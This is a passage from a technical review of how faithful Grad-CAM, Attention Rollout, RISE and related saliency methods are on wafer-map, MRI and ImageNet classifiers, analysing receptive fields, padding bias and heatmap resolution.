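| Ordering on ViT-Tiny | Deletion AUC | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Rollout, 12 layers | 0.211 | 3 |
| Final-layer attention | 0.367 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM on the final layer | 0.492 | 1 |
| Random | 0.480 | 1 |

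The gap between Rollout on ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks is about 0.30. Jia and colleagues attribute 42% of it to reading attention directly, since final-layer attention beat Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny by 0.125, and 52% to combining many layers, since Rollout beat final-layer attention by 0.156. They attribute the remaining 6% to the two effects not simply adding up, but that remainder is also just the difference between Grad-CAM's score on ViT-Tiny and its average score on the convolutional networks.

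The split depends on the training run. Grad-CAM's 0.492 comes from the run in which Rollout scored 0.221. If the three final-layer scores of 0.340, 0.401 and 0.359 are listed in the same run order as the other results, final-layer attention scored 0.340 in that run. Reading attention directly would then account for 56% of that run's gap between Rollout and Grad-CAM, and combining layers for 44%, reversing which contributes more.

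### Zero gradients in the final layer

More seriously, the Grad-CAM map for ViT-Tiny may have contained no information. Jia and colleagues show a blank map for a Center wafer and say this is expected for a non-convolutional network. The choice of layer is a more specific possible explanation.

ViT-Tiny's final layer outputs one vector for each of the 256 patches, plus one for the class token. The linear layer uses only the class token's vector, so changing a patch's vector at this point can't change the logit, and the logit's gradient with respect to each patch vector is zero. If Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the patches, every channel weight is zero and the map is blank. The patches influence the logit earlier in the same layer, where attention passes information from them to the class token.

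MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, a guide from an image-classification toolkit, warns against this mistake. It tells users not to choose the output of the last attention block, because the gradient for every token except the class token will be zero there. The pytorch-grad-cam documentation recommends the normalisation at the start of the last block, before the attention step. Cheng (2025) adds that the other tokens in the last layer remain untrained, because only the class token goes into the final linear layer.

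In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw the same effect in ViT-B/16, a larger transformer trained on ImageNet. When they averaged gradients over the patches, the final-layer maps became nearly blank, while intermediate layers often gave more plausible ones. They count well over 100 reasonable ways to apply Grad-CAM to this one network. Of the 175 papers they reviewed that used Grad-CAM or similar methods on such transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks.

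Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last encoder layer, and they describe gradient checks only for the two convolutional networks. If the ViT-Tiny maps were blank throughout, the score of 0.492 reflects the order in which the software sorted tied pixels, and the 42% would measure the advantage of attention over having no heatmap. Repeating the test with the layer that pytorch-grad-cam recommends would show whether this happened. The 0.156 difference between Rollout and final-layer attention does not depend on Grad-CAM.

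### Grad-CAM and attention on breast scans

Grad-CAM did work on a transformer that Poolpol and colleagues used to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tested 116 scans, deleting patches by blocking them from the transformer's attention instead of painting over them.

| Ordering | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.637 |
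| Final-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Grad-CAM, averaged over classes | 0.475 | 0.528 |
| Random | 0.512 | 0.505 |

Grad-CAM beat both attention methods, contrary to the first prediction of the native-readout hypothesis. Combining many layers didn't help, since Rollout scored almost the same as final-layer attention.

The comparison somewhat favors Grad-CAM, because it uses information about the class being explained and the attention methods do not. Poolpol and colleagues therefore made a version of Grad-CAM that uses absolute gradients and averages the maps over all three classes. This version did worse than attention on both tests, so much of Grad-CAM's advantage seems to come from the class-specific information in the gradient, which Rollout lacks. The network was only 57% accurate, and the ranking may differ for more accurate classifiers.

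### Grad-CAM as a direct readout

Networks that end in pooling raise a further problem for the hypothesis. In ResNet18+CBAM, for example, the final linear layer assigns each cell an exact share of the logit, and Grad-CAM recovers these shares before the ReLU. Yet Jia and colleagues write that a convolutional network has no built-in mechanism for selecting the locations behind a class decision.

Rollout is less direct in this sense. Attention weights show how much information the class token takes from each patch, but not whether that information raises or lowers a given logit. Rollout also averages over the attention heads and leaves out the processing between attention steps. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the network does not carry out Rollout's calculation when it classifies an image. Yet Grad-CAM on ResNet18+CBAM did far worse than Rollout on ViT-Tiny, which suggests that directness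 is not the main factor.

Swin-Tiny provides only weak support. Its Deletion AUC of 0.432 lies between those of ViT-Tiny and the convolutional networks, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign that its structure is intermediate. But a random ordering also scored lower on Swin-Tiny than on the convolutional networks, so part of the difference does not come from the heatmap. Its Insertion AUC was also the lowest of the four. Swin-Tiny has no class token, so Rollout could not be used for comparison on the same network.

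On MVTec AD, where the ranking of the networks reversed, the attention methods did poorly on ViT-Tiny: Rollout had a Deletion AUC of 0.770 and final-layer attention had 0.857. Jia and colleagues suggest that the hypothesis applies best to networks trained from scratch on similar data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet may base their decisions on features that their attention matrices only partly reflect.

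Jia and colleagues also call the hypothesis a compatibility principle for a specified test, not a rule about which method is best, and note that RISE beat every native method on wafer maps. They describe the 42% and 52% as a path-dependent breakdown of one result, because switching from Rollout to final-layer attention changes more than the number of layers. Neither ablation isolates the effect of grid size, which was 16 × 16 cells for Attention Rollout on the wafer maps and 2 × 2 for Grad-CAM on Swin-Tiny. They propose training a transformer with larger patches to test how much of Rollout's advantage comes from its finer grid.

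## Matching feature-map cells to input pixels

On ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM divides the logit exactly among the cells of the last feature map, yet its pixel ranking did no better than chance on wafer maps. To get from cells to pixels, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and overlays it. This assumes that each cell corresponds to the pixels beneath it, but in a deep network a cell can depend on pixels far outside that block.

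### Theoretical receptive fields

A cell's receptive field is the part of the input image that can influence the cell. Every filter wider than one position enlarges this field. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three successive 3 × 3 convolutions, after which one cell depends on 7 × 7 pixels. The field grows faster once a layer moves its filter by more than one position at a time, because neighbouring cells then lie further apart in the image.

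*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width of the field for a network with $L$ layers:

$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. The product is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells as they enter layer $l$. For ResNet-18, the formula gives:

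| Part of ResNet-18 | Filters | Distance between cells (pixels) | Added width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | one 7 × 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Max pooling | one 3 × 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Stage 1 | four 3 × 3 | 4 | 32 |
| Stage 2 | four 3 × 3 | 4, then 8 | 56 |
| Stage 3 | four 3 × 3 | 8, then 16 | 112 |
| Stage 4 | four 3 × 3 | 16, then 32 | 224 |

Adding the initial 1 gives a receptive field 435 pixels wide, nearly seven times the width of a 64 × 64 wafer map, so every cell in the last stage can depend on every pixel. The same formula gives 2,071 pixels for DenseNet121. In ResNet18+CBAM, the attention modules also pool over whole feature maps, so each cell would depend on the entire image whatever the image's size.

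If both networks use the standard strides, they reduce a wafer map to a grid of only 2 × 2 cells.

The formulas also give the centre of each receptive field. In ResNet-18, the centres lie at pixels 0 and 32 in each direction, but the enlarged heatmap places the two cells at about 16 and 48. Each cell therefore appears about 16 pixels too far right and too far down. This shift is 7% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph but a quarter of the width of a wafer map. In DenseNet121, the centres lie at pixels 14 and 46, so the shift is only about 2 pixels.

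### Effective receptive fields

A pixel inside a cell's theoretical receptive field may have almost no influence on the cell. Pixels near the centre of the field can affect the cell through many more paths than pixels at the edge. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved that, under simplifying assumptions, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The effective receptive field is the region where this influence is still noticeable.

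For $n$ layers of 3 × 3 filters with equal weights and a stride of one, the influence curve has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2n/3}$ pixels. With 20 layers, the standard deviation is about 3.7 pixels, so roughly 95% of the influence in each direction comes from a band 15 pixels wide, although the theoretical receptive field is 41 pixels wide.

The effective receptive field remains smaller than the theoretical one after training. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network on 32 × 32 images. Its theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, but its effective field still did not fill the image. In a second network, which labelled street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 afterwards.

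If ResNet-18 had the same ratio as the street-scene network, its effective field would be about 130 pixels wide. On a 224-pixel photograph, a cell would then depend mostly on its own part of the picture. On a wafer map, even a cell centred on the left edge would still respond, though weakly, to the right edge. These estimates are rough because the two networks differ and no one seems to have measured the effective field of the wafer networks. It would be easy to measure by computing one cell's gradient with respect to every input pixel and adding up the positive gradients over many images.

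### How an exact split can misplace the evidence

A strip of four pixels shows what can go wrong. Suppose the input is [0, 0, 0, 6] and only the last pixel contains evidence. One convolution turns the strip into two cells, using a filter that is seven pixels wide, moves two pixels at a time, and reads zeros beyond the ends of the strip. The filter's last weight, which applies to the pixel three places to the right of the centre, is 1, and all its other weights are 0.

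The first cell is centred on the first pixel, so it takes the value of the fourth pixel, 6. The second cell is centred on the third pixel, so it takes a zero from the padding beyond the strip. The feature map is [6, 0]. With global average pooling and a class weight of 1, the logit is 3, and Grad-CAM correctly attributes all of it to the first cell.

Enlarging the map puts the first cell over the left half of the strip. The deletion test then removes the pixels from left to right, and the logit stays at 3 until the last one is removed. A random order would, on average, remove that pixel much earlier, so the heatmap scores worse than chance even though its attribution to the cells is exact.

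Real networks rarely shift evidence this cleanly, since pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field usually influence it most. But if a cell collects some evidence from every part of the image, its share of the logit can be large and correct yet a poor measure of how much the pixels beneath it matter.

### A network with a blind strip

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested Grad-CAM on networks that cannot use part of the image. They began with a theorem about a small network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling, and a linear layer with a separate weight for every cell. They set the weights for the lower half of the pooled map to zero and drew the others at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$. Apart from a narrow border, the lower half of the image then cannot affect the logit.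 With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value in cell $(i,j)$ still satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \ge \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\,\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

The feature map has $h\times w$ cells before pooling and $h'\times w'$ after it, and $m$ is the image patch that the filter covers at a given cell. The bound is positive wherever this patch is not completely black, including in the unused lower half. Only the upper half determines each channel's average gradient, but Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by that average.

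The theorem covers only untrained networks, and its result depends on the final ReLU. The random weights are symmetric around zero, so before the ReLU an unused cell is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves a positive average. The theorem therefore shows only that unused cells are highlighted some of the time.

To test whether the effect persists after training, Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a modified VGG16 on ImageNet. Its last feature maps had 14 rows of cells, and they fixed the next layer's weights for the bottom nine rows at zero. The top five rows still responded to pixels well below them, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still classified reasonably well, with a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

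They tested it on two sets of 100 images. Each image showed two animals of the same class, one above the other, with the lower animal largely in the blind strip. The images in one set combined pieces of real photographs, and an image generator produced the other set. The score is the L2 norm of the heatmap inside the strip, as a percentage of the L2 norm of the whole heatmap.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
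|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A faithful map would score zero, and a uniform one about 49. The Grad-CAM maps were therefore definitely wrong, but they had much less intensity in the strip than a uniform map would have. The error was also more likely with these images because the strip contained a second animal of the right class.

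HiResCAM scored perfectly, but its maps left blank many pixels that could change the output. The five usable rows of cells lie over the top 80 rows of pixels, while their receptive fields reach down to about row 170. The maps were blank from row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image. HiResCAM avoided the unused cells, but it still assigned each remaining cell's value to the pixels directly beneath it.

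### Networks with global average pooling

The blind-strip result requires a layer after the feature maps that can treat two cells of the same channel differently, such as VGG16's first fully connected layer, which has separate weights for every cell. The result cannot occur in a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, because every cell in a channel then has the same weight.

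Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove their theorem for a network that ends in a single linear layer and keeps the feature-map cells separate as they enter it. The theorem does not cover ResNet, which pools the cells before its linear layer. They justify the single linear layer by noting that this ending has been common since ResNet, and they leave an extension to ResNet-like networks for future work.

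The blind-strip result therefore doesn't explain the wafer scores for ResNet18+CBAM. It is less clear whether it explains those for DenseNet121, because the ReLU after that network's heatmap layer can zero out individual cells.

### DiFull: photographs that cannot matter

A second test seems at first to contradict this, because it finds the same kind of error in ResNet-18. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, by Rao, Böhle and Schiele, uses 2 × 2 grids of ImageNet photographs. In its DiFull test, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the other three photographs cannot affect its logits.

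When Rao and colleagues used Grad-CAM to explain the top left photograph, it also highlighted the bottom right one, which showed the same class. They attribute this to Grad-CAM's pooling of gradients. Layer-CAM, a related method that does not pool gradients, did not have this problem.

The error appears in ResNet-18 because the separate heads replace global pooling with pooling over one photograph, which makes the gradient constant in a quarter of the cells and zero in the rest. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all the cells and applies that average to every cell. Up to a constant factor, the resulting map would be correct if the network had pooled over all four photographs, as an ordinary ResNet-18 would. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is a constructed setting not found in typical networks.

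Their DiPart test keeps the separate heads but lets the receptive fields extend into neighbouring photographs, which is closer to normal use. Most results were very similar to DiFull's. But when methods based on plain gradients were applied to earlier layers, more of the heatmap fell on the wrong photographs, which Rao and colleagues attribute to overlapping receptive fields. So cells do pick up evidence from neighbouring regions, but apparently not much when each region is a full-sized photograph.

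### Wafer maps with a fixed hot corner

The mismatch looks much worse on wafer maps. Jia and colleagues show heatmaps for one confidently classified wafer from each of the nine classes, without overlaying them on the wafers. ResNet18+CBAM's heatmaps all have nearly the same blob in the upper left corner. DenseNet121's are mostly hottest in the lower left or lower right, depending on the class, and do not follow the shape of the defect. The two networks' heatmaps rarely highlight the same corner for the same wafer, although the networks classify about equally well.

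A 2 × 2 grid almost always peaks in a corner once enlarged, so the blobs' position is less surprising than their consistency. If each corner were equally likely, all nine maps would share the same corner about once in 65,000 times. But nine hand-picked examples are a small sample, and the nearly blank map for another Center wafer was an exception.

Jia and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each heatmap and the positions of the failed chips, using all 594 heatmaps per network. The correlation averaged 0.037 for ResNet18+CBAM and 0.015 for DenseNet121, compared with 0.318 for Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny. They call the first two averages indistinguishable from zero. With this many images, the ResNet18+CBAM average is probably slightly above zero, but it is far too small to be useful.

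If the wafer fills the frame, about two-thirds of each 16 × 16-pixel corner block is background, which helps explain why deleting the hottest pixels had so little effect on ResNet18+CBAM.

ResNet18+CBAM's heatmap may still be accurate at the level of cells, since a hot upper left cell does contribute the most to the logit. But that cell's receptive field covers the whole wafer and is centred on a background pixel in the corner, while the lower right cell's field is centred on the middle of the wafer. If the cell whose field is centred nearest the failed chips always contributed most, the lower right cell should be hottest for a central defect. Something other than distance must be raising the upper left cell's contribution.

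The cause is probably the network itself rather than the training images. Jia and colleagues randomly flipped and rotated the images, so defects should have appeared about equally often in every corner.

### Uneven padding as a possible cause

Convolutional layers usually surround their input with zeros so that the filter can be centred on cells at the border. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, found that the filter can use this padding unevenly. When a 3 × 3 filter moves two positions at a time across an even number of cells, it uses the zeros on the left and top but never reaches those on the right and bottom.

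In ResNet-18, this happens at all five layers that shrink the grid, unless the image width is one more than a multiple of 32, such as 65. With an image width of 64, the last of these layers shrinks a 4 × 4 grid to 2 × 2. The upper left cell, which was always hot, has the most padding, with zeros for five of its filter's nine inputs. The upper right and lower left cells have three zeros each, and the lower right cell has none.

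Such effects can be large. Alsallakh and colleagues studied a traffic-light detector that gave a clearly visible light a score of only 7% when the light fell in one horizontal band of the image. Moving the picture up or down made the light detectable again. Retraining the detector with images padded with mirrored pixels instead of zeros raised its average precision from 49.6% to 57% at a common threshold. The benefit was smaller for ImageNet classifiers. Training ResNet-18 on 225-pixel instead of 224-pixel images raised its accuracy from 69.9% to 70.3%.

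Nobody appears to have tested whether uneven padding caused the fixed corners in the wafer networks. One reason to doubt it is that Grad-CAM clearly beat chance on the ResNet18+CBAM network for MVTec AD, which used 256-pixel images that also lead to uneven padding. However, that network's final grid has 8 × 8 cells, 36 of which do not touch the border, whereas every cell in a 2 × 2 grid is a corner cell.

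DenseNet121 should be less affected, because three of its five downsampling steps use 2 × 2 windows without padding. Its hot corner also varies with the class, but a fixed pattern in the feature maps could still cause this, since each class weights the channels differently. Alsallakh and colleagues saw something similar in their detector, where one pattern raised the background score and lowered the traffic-light score.

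The last attention module in ResNet18+CBAM is another possible source of bias. It computes a multiplier for each cell of the 2 × 2 grid with a 7 × 7 filter. Because the filter is much larger than the grid, a different part of it covers the grid for each cell, so the module could learn to boost the same corner in every image. The attention maps from two earlier modules show coarse patterns by quadrant for one wafer.

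An empty image would quickly test both ideas. Without padding, every cell would have the same value, so any difference between the corners must come from how the network treats its borders. Flipping a wafer image left to right would show whether the hot corner moves with the defect. Retraining with mirrored or wrap-around padding would then isolate the effect of zero padding. Using 65-pixel images would be a less clean test because it would also change the final grid to 3 × 3.

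### Ranking one image's pixels with another's heatmap

None of these tests measures how much a heatmap's score depends on the image it is supposed to explain. A simple control would be to run the deletion test on each image twice, once in the order given by its own heatmap and once in the order given by another image's heatmap. The random ordering would remain as a third score for comparison.

If a network's heatmaps are nearly the same for every image, an image's own heatmap and one borrowed from another image will score nearly the same. On ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM's lead over a random ordering was only 0.012. If a borrowed heatmap did equally well, this lead would come from the fixed corner and not from anything specific to the wafer. If the borrowed heatmap scored clearly worse, Grad-CAM would be capturing some information about the individual image.

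The choice of donor image matters for DenseNet121 because the hot corner in its heatmaps depends on the class. A heatmap from another wafer of the same class would keep that class's usual corner, but one from a different class often would not. Testing both kinds of donor would separate the heatmap's information about the class from its information about the particular wafer. Blank maps need random tie-breaking here too.

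The control would be just as useful where Grad-CAM scores well. On ImageNet, part of its good score could come from highlighting the middle of the frame. Heatmaps borrowed from other images would still tend to highlight the middle but would no longer match the individual photograph, so the drop in score would show how much of the score depends on that match.

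## Spatial smoothing and low resolution

A heatmap can also lose information between cells and pixels if it is too blurred. Jia and colleagues propose that Grad-CAM's weighted activations are low-pass, so they keep slow variation across the image and lose fine detail. This smoothness would make the heatmaps pleasant to look at but stop them from picking out the few pixels that decide the class. They did not test this directly, but the networks' geometry and several other experiments provide ways to check it.

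### How the heatmap becomes smooth

Most of the smoothing comes from stride. ResNet-18 halves the width five times, which reduces a 64-pixel-wide wafer map to 2 cells across.

Global average pooling gives every cell of a channel the same gradient, so it adds no detail. Bilinear interpolation only blends neighbouring cells, so it can't create a peak between two cell centres.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found checkerboard patterns in gradients taken all the way back to the input pixels, and traced them mainly to max pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient flows back only to that value's position and its neighbours get zero. Replacing max pooling with average pooling weakened the pattern. An untrained ResNet50 had it too, so it comes from the network's design rather than its training. Grad-CAM avoids most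 of this noise because it stops at a late layer.

Enlargement alone is enough to explain why Grad-CAM heatmaps look smooth, because four random numbers on a 2 × 2 grid would look just as smooth when enlarged to 64 × 64 pixels. Jia and colleagues instead attribute the smoothness to Grad-CAM's distance from the network's decision mechanism.

### The resolution limit

A map of *n* × *n* cells can't show detail finer than about *n*/2 cycles per image, because each cycle (a change from bright to dark and back) needs at least one bright cell and one dark one. Interpolation adds slight kinks at the cell centres, but the cell values determine these kinks, so they contain no further information.

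Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues express the same limit in terms of the target's size. A target that covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image occupies about

$$n(\rho)=\rho\,HW$$

cells of a map with $H \times W$ cells. A target less than one cell wide can fall between two cell centres, in which case no choice of channel weights puts the map's peak inside it. To leave some margin, they ask for two cells in each direction, or about four in total.

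| Network and input width | Grid | Finest detail (cycles per image) | Share of the image in four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer networks with Grad-CAM, 64 pixels | 2 × 2 | 1 | 100% |
| ResNet50, 224 pixels | 7 × 7 | 3.5 | 8.2% |
| MVTec AD networks with Grad-CAM, 256 pixels | 8 × 8 | 4 | 6.3% |
| VGG-16, 224 pixels | 14 × 14 | 7 | 2.0% |

On the wafer networks' 2 × 2 grid, only a target that fills the whole image covers four cells.

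The deletion test tightens this limit because it uses only the order of the pixels. Adding a constant to every value in the map, or multiplying every value by a positive constant, does not change that order. The four values of a 2 × 2 map therefore provide only two free parameters for ordering 4,096 pixels.

### Evidence in one quadrant or in all four

Even so, a 2 × 2 map can score far better than chance. Suppose that a network's probability falls from 1 to 0 in proportion to the evidence removed, and that the test deletes one quadrant of the image at a time, with the pixels inside each quadrant in random order. If a share $e_k$ of the evidence lies in the quadrant deleted in position $k$, the expected score is

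$$\text{Deletion AUC}=\sum_{k=1}^{4} e_k\,\frac{2k-1}{8}$$

When all the evidence lies in one quadrant, the score depends on when the test reaches it.

| Position of the quadrant with the evidence | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|
| First | 0.125 |
| Second | 0.375 |
| Third | 0.625 |
| Fourth | 0.875 |

If all the evidence is in one quadrant, ranking that quadrant first scores 0.125, and a random order averages 0.5. If the evidence is spread evenly over the four quadrants, every order scores 0.5. If one quadrant holds 70% of the evidence and the others hold 10% each, the best order scores 0.275.

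A coarse map thus forces a random score only for some patterns of evidence, such as small spots scattered evenly over a leaf. If the spots cover a tenth of every cell, a perfect pixel ranking scores 0.05, but no ranking of whole cells can do better than 0.5. Coarseness matters much less for a compact object inside a single cell. On a 7 × 7 grid, deleting the right cell first scores about 0.01, so finer detail could hardly improve the result.

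The position of the evidence matters as well as its size. A small cluster in the middle of a wafer touches all four quadrants. After bilinear enlargement, the value at the exact centre is the mean of the four cells, so the centre can't rank first unless all the pixels tie. If one corner is hot and the other three are equally cold, the test deletes about 35% of the image before it reaches the centre. ResNet18+CBAM, whose heatmaps were usually hottest in the upper left corner, scored 0.367 on Center wafers. The similarity to 35% may be a coincidence, since the other three corners need not be equally cold.

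Coarseness is a poor explanation for the scores on wafers with a local defect. A defect in one part of the wafer (Loc) or the rim (Edge-Loc) often lies mainly in one quadrant, so these classes should suit a 2 × 2 map best. Yet the two convolutional networks scored between 0.548 and 0.745 on them, worse than their averages over all classes. They did better on Donut wafers, at 0.312 and 0.384, where the defect surrounds the centre and touches every quadrant. This is the opposite of what coarseness alone would produce, and it fits better with heatmaps that highlight the wrong corner. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because random orderings may also score differently on each class.

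In this simple network, coarseness also can only move a score towards chance, so it can't explain heatmaps that reliably score worse than random, as on the plant leaves and colonoscopy images.

### Coarse maps that score well

Smooth heatmaps can still score well. RISE also produces them, because it averages thousands of enlarged 8 × 8 masks, but its Deletion AUCs on the wafer networks were between 0.091 and 0.130.

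This does not rule out the 2 × 2 grid as a cause, however. RISE's 8 × 8 masks have 16 times as many cells and can vary over four cycles per image instead of one. RISE also shifts each mask by a random offset, so its map isn't tied to one fixed grid. A cluster that straddles four of Grad-CAM's cells can sit in the middle of a RISE cell in some of the masks.

The comparison is fairer on ImageNet, where Petsiuk and colleagues used 7 × 7 masks and ResNet50's last feature maps are also 7 × 7. RISE's advantage on deletion was much smaller there (0.108 against 0.123 for Grad-CAM), so the large gap on wafer maps may come partly from the difference in grid size.

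Finer masks are not always better either. On MVTec AD, Jia and colleagues tried RISE with three mask sizes.

| Network | 8 × 8 masks | 16 × 16 masks | 32 × 32 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.839 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.939 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.709 | 0.855 | 0.795 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.656 | 0.989 | 0.914 |

Only ResNet18+CBAM improved with the finest masks, and the improvement was slight. The two finer settings used 50 images instead of 200. Finer masks also usually need more samples to give a stable map, so noise could have hidden some of the benefit of the extra detail.

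Low resolution is also unlikely to explain why Grad-CAM did worse than random deletion on colonoscopy images. The average polyp covered about 15% of the frame. EfficientNet-B0 normally reduces a 256-pixel image to 8 × 8 cells, so such a polyp would occupy nearly ten of them, well above the four-cell threshold.

Jia and colleagues also argue that grid size is not the main factor, because Grad-CAM scored poorly on ViT-Tiny even with a 16 × 16 grid. But the ViT-Tiny heatmaps may have been blank.

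### Filtering out fine detail on purpose

Muzellec and colleagues found that removing fine detail often raised a ranking's score, which suggests that a good ranking need not depend on that detail. Their method, FORGrad, takes the gradient of the output with respect to every input pixel, removes the part above a cut-off frequency, and builds the heatmap from the rest. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and heatmap method, using 1,280 ImageNet images, and tested the result on another 1,280.

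The score is the Insertion AUC minus the Deletion AUC. Both tests set missing pixels to zero, so a random pixel ordering scores about zero. SmoothGrad, one of the filtered methods, averages the pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | ResNet50 | ResNet50, filtered | ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel gradients | 0.18 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
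| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – | 0.03 | – |
| RISE | 0.41 | – | 0.13 | – |

On ResNet50, filtering the gradient made integrated gradients score as well as Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad score better, but on ConvNeXt it made integrated gradients worse. When Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off, their options included leaving the gradient unfiltered, so the setting that looked best on the first set of images was not the best on the second.

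For the method that multiplies the gradient by the input, the best cut-off was 10, and a cut-off of 5 made the map too diffuse. Muzellec and colleagues give these values in cycles per image and count 224 as unfiltered, but an image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles. The values may therefore refer to the full width of the frequency band, in which case a cut-off of 10 keeps about 5 cycles per image. Either way, the best cut-off was not far from the limits of a 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 grid, which are 3.5 and 7 cycles, so Grad-CAM's resolution seems roughly adequate for photographs. A 2 × 2 grid keeps far less detail, although the best cut-off for wafer maps could be quite different.

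The high frequencies also seem to contain little information about how the network responds to small changes. Muzellec and colleagues altered images slightly and used the gradient to predict the change in output. Heavily filtered gradients predicted it almost as well as the originals, while shuffled gradients and random noise did much worse.

#### Insertion improved more than deletion

The combined score doesn't show that filtering affects insertion and deletion differently, which matters because Jia and colleagues' proposal concerns deletion. In a second experiment, Muzellec and colleagues used random noise as the fill and reported the two tests separately. Filtering plain gradients clearly improved the Insertion AUC, from 0.27 to 0.37, but slightly worsened the Deletion AUC, where lower is better, from 0.08 to 0.09. Six of the seven gradient methods they filtered improved on insertion,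 but on deletion only one improved and five got worse.

Smoothing may help insertion because the test then restores connected patches that the network can recognise, whereas deleting scattered pixels can disrupt the image quickly even if the ranking is imprecise. Deletion scores worsened by at most 0.03, which is weak evidence that low-pass maps are bad at picking out decisive pixels.

A control with random maps showed a larger effect. Muzellec and colleagues placed a soft blob at a random position in each of 1,000 otherwise empty maps, then made scattered versions by moving the blob's pixels to random positions. Neither set of maps contained any information about the network.

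| Random map | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth blob | 0.205 | 0.187 |
| Scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 |

On deletion, the smooth maps scored 0.067 worse than the scattered ones, so a smooth heatmap may start at a disadvantage against a random ordering of single pixels. The exact size of this disadvantage is uncertain because the pixels in the empty part of each map probably tied, and the sorting routine would then have determined much of the order.

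#### The same grid with different results

In their standard designs, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt both reduce a 224-pixel image to 7 × 7 cells. In the main experiment, with the same kind of photographs and the same fill, Grad-CAM scored 0.31 on one network and 0.03 on the other. The lower score is close to chance and below the 0.041 difference for the scattered random maps.

Grid size can't explain this contrast. RISE also did much worse on ConvNeXt, at 0.13, so part of the difference probably comes from how that network responds to missing pixels. The choice of layer could also contribute, since ConvNeXt's blocks contain several operations after their last spatial convolution. Grad-CAM's good scores on ImageNet came from VGG-16 and ResNet50, and the contrast suggests they may not carry over to other networks.

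### When smoothing changes the explanation

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, are more sceptical of smoothing. They regard the fine-grained variation in pixel gradients as a sign of sharp transitions in the network itself, caused partly by its ReLUs. Many heatmap methods in effect explain a smoother substitute for the network. The substitute may behave differently from the network, and two networks that behave differently could get the same explanation.

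To measure this, they compute a heatmap's expected frequency,

$$\mathrm{EF}=\int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega,$$

where $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency $\omega$. A smooth map has a low value. The "explanation gap" is the absolute difference between a method's expected frequency and that of the plain gradient.

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the largest gap of the methods tested, at 0.130 on ResNet50 and 0.041 on a vision transformer. SmoothGrad's gaps were 0.017 and 0.001. (All these values are multiplied by 10,000.) The plain gradient's expected frequency on ResNet50 was 0.263, and subtracting the gap gives 0.133 for Grad-CAM, about half as high. The published table lists 1.133, which is probably a misprint. On a simpler convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, SmoothGrad had a slightly larger gap than Grad-CAM, at 0.104 against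 0.097.

These results confirm that Grad-CAM is smoother than the plain gradient, but not that it ranks pixels worse. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, yet it scored only 0.18 on ResNet50 in Muzellec and colleagues' test, compared with 0.31 for Grad-CAM. The gap also does not measure position. Moving a heatmap's hot region to the other side of the image can leave its frequencies unchanged, so the gap would not detect the misplaced evidence that seems to be a problem on wafer maps.

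Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest making the network smoother instead of the heatmap. They replaced each ReLU with SoftPlus,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1+e^{\beta x}\right),$$

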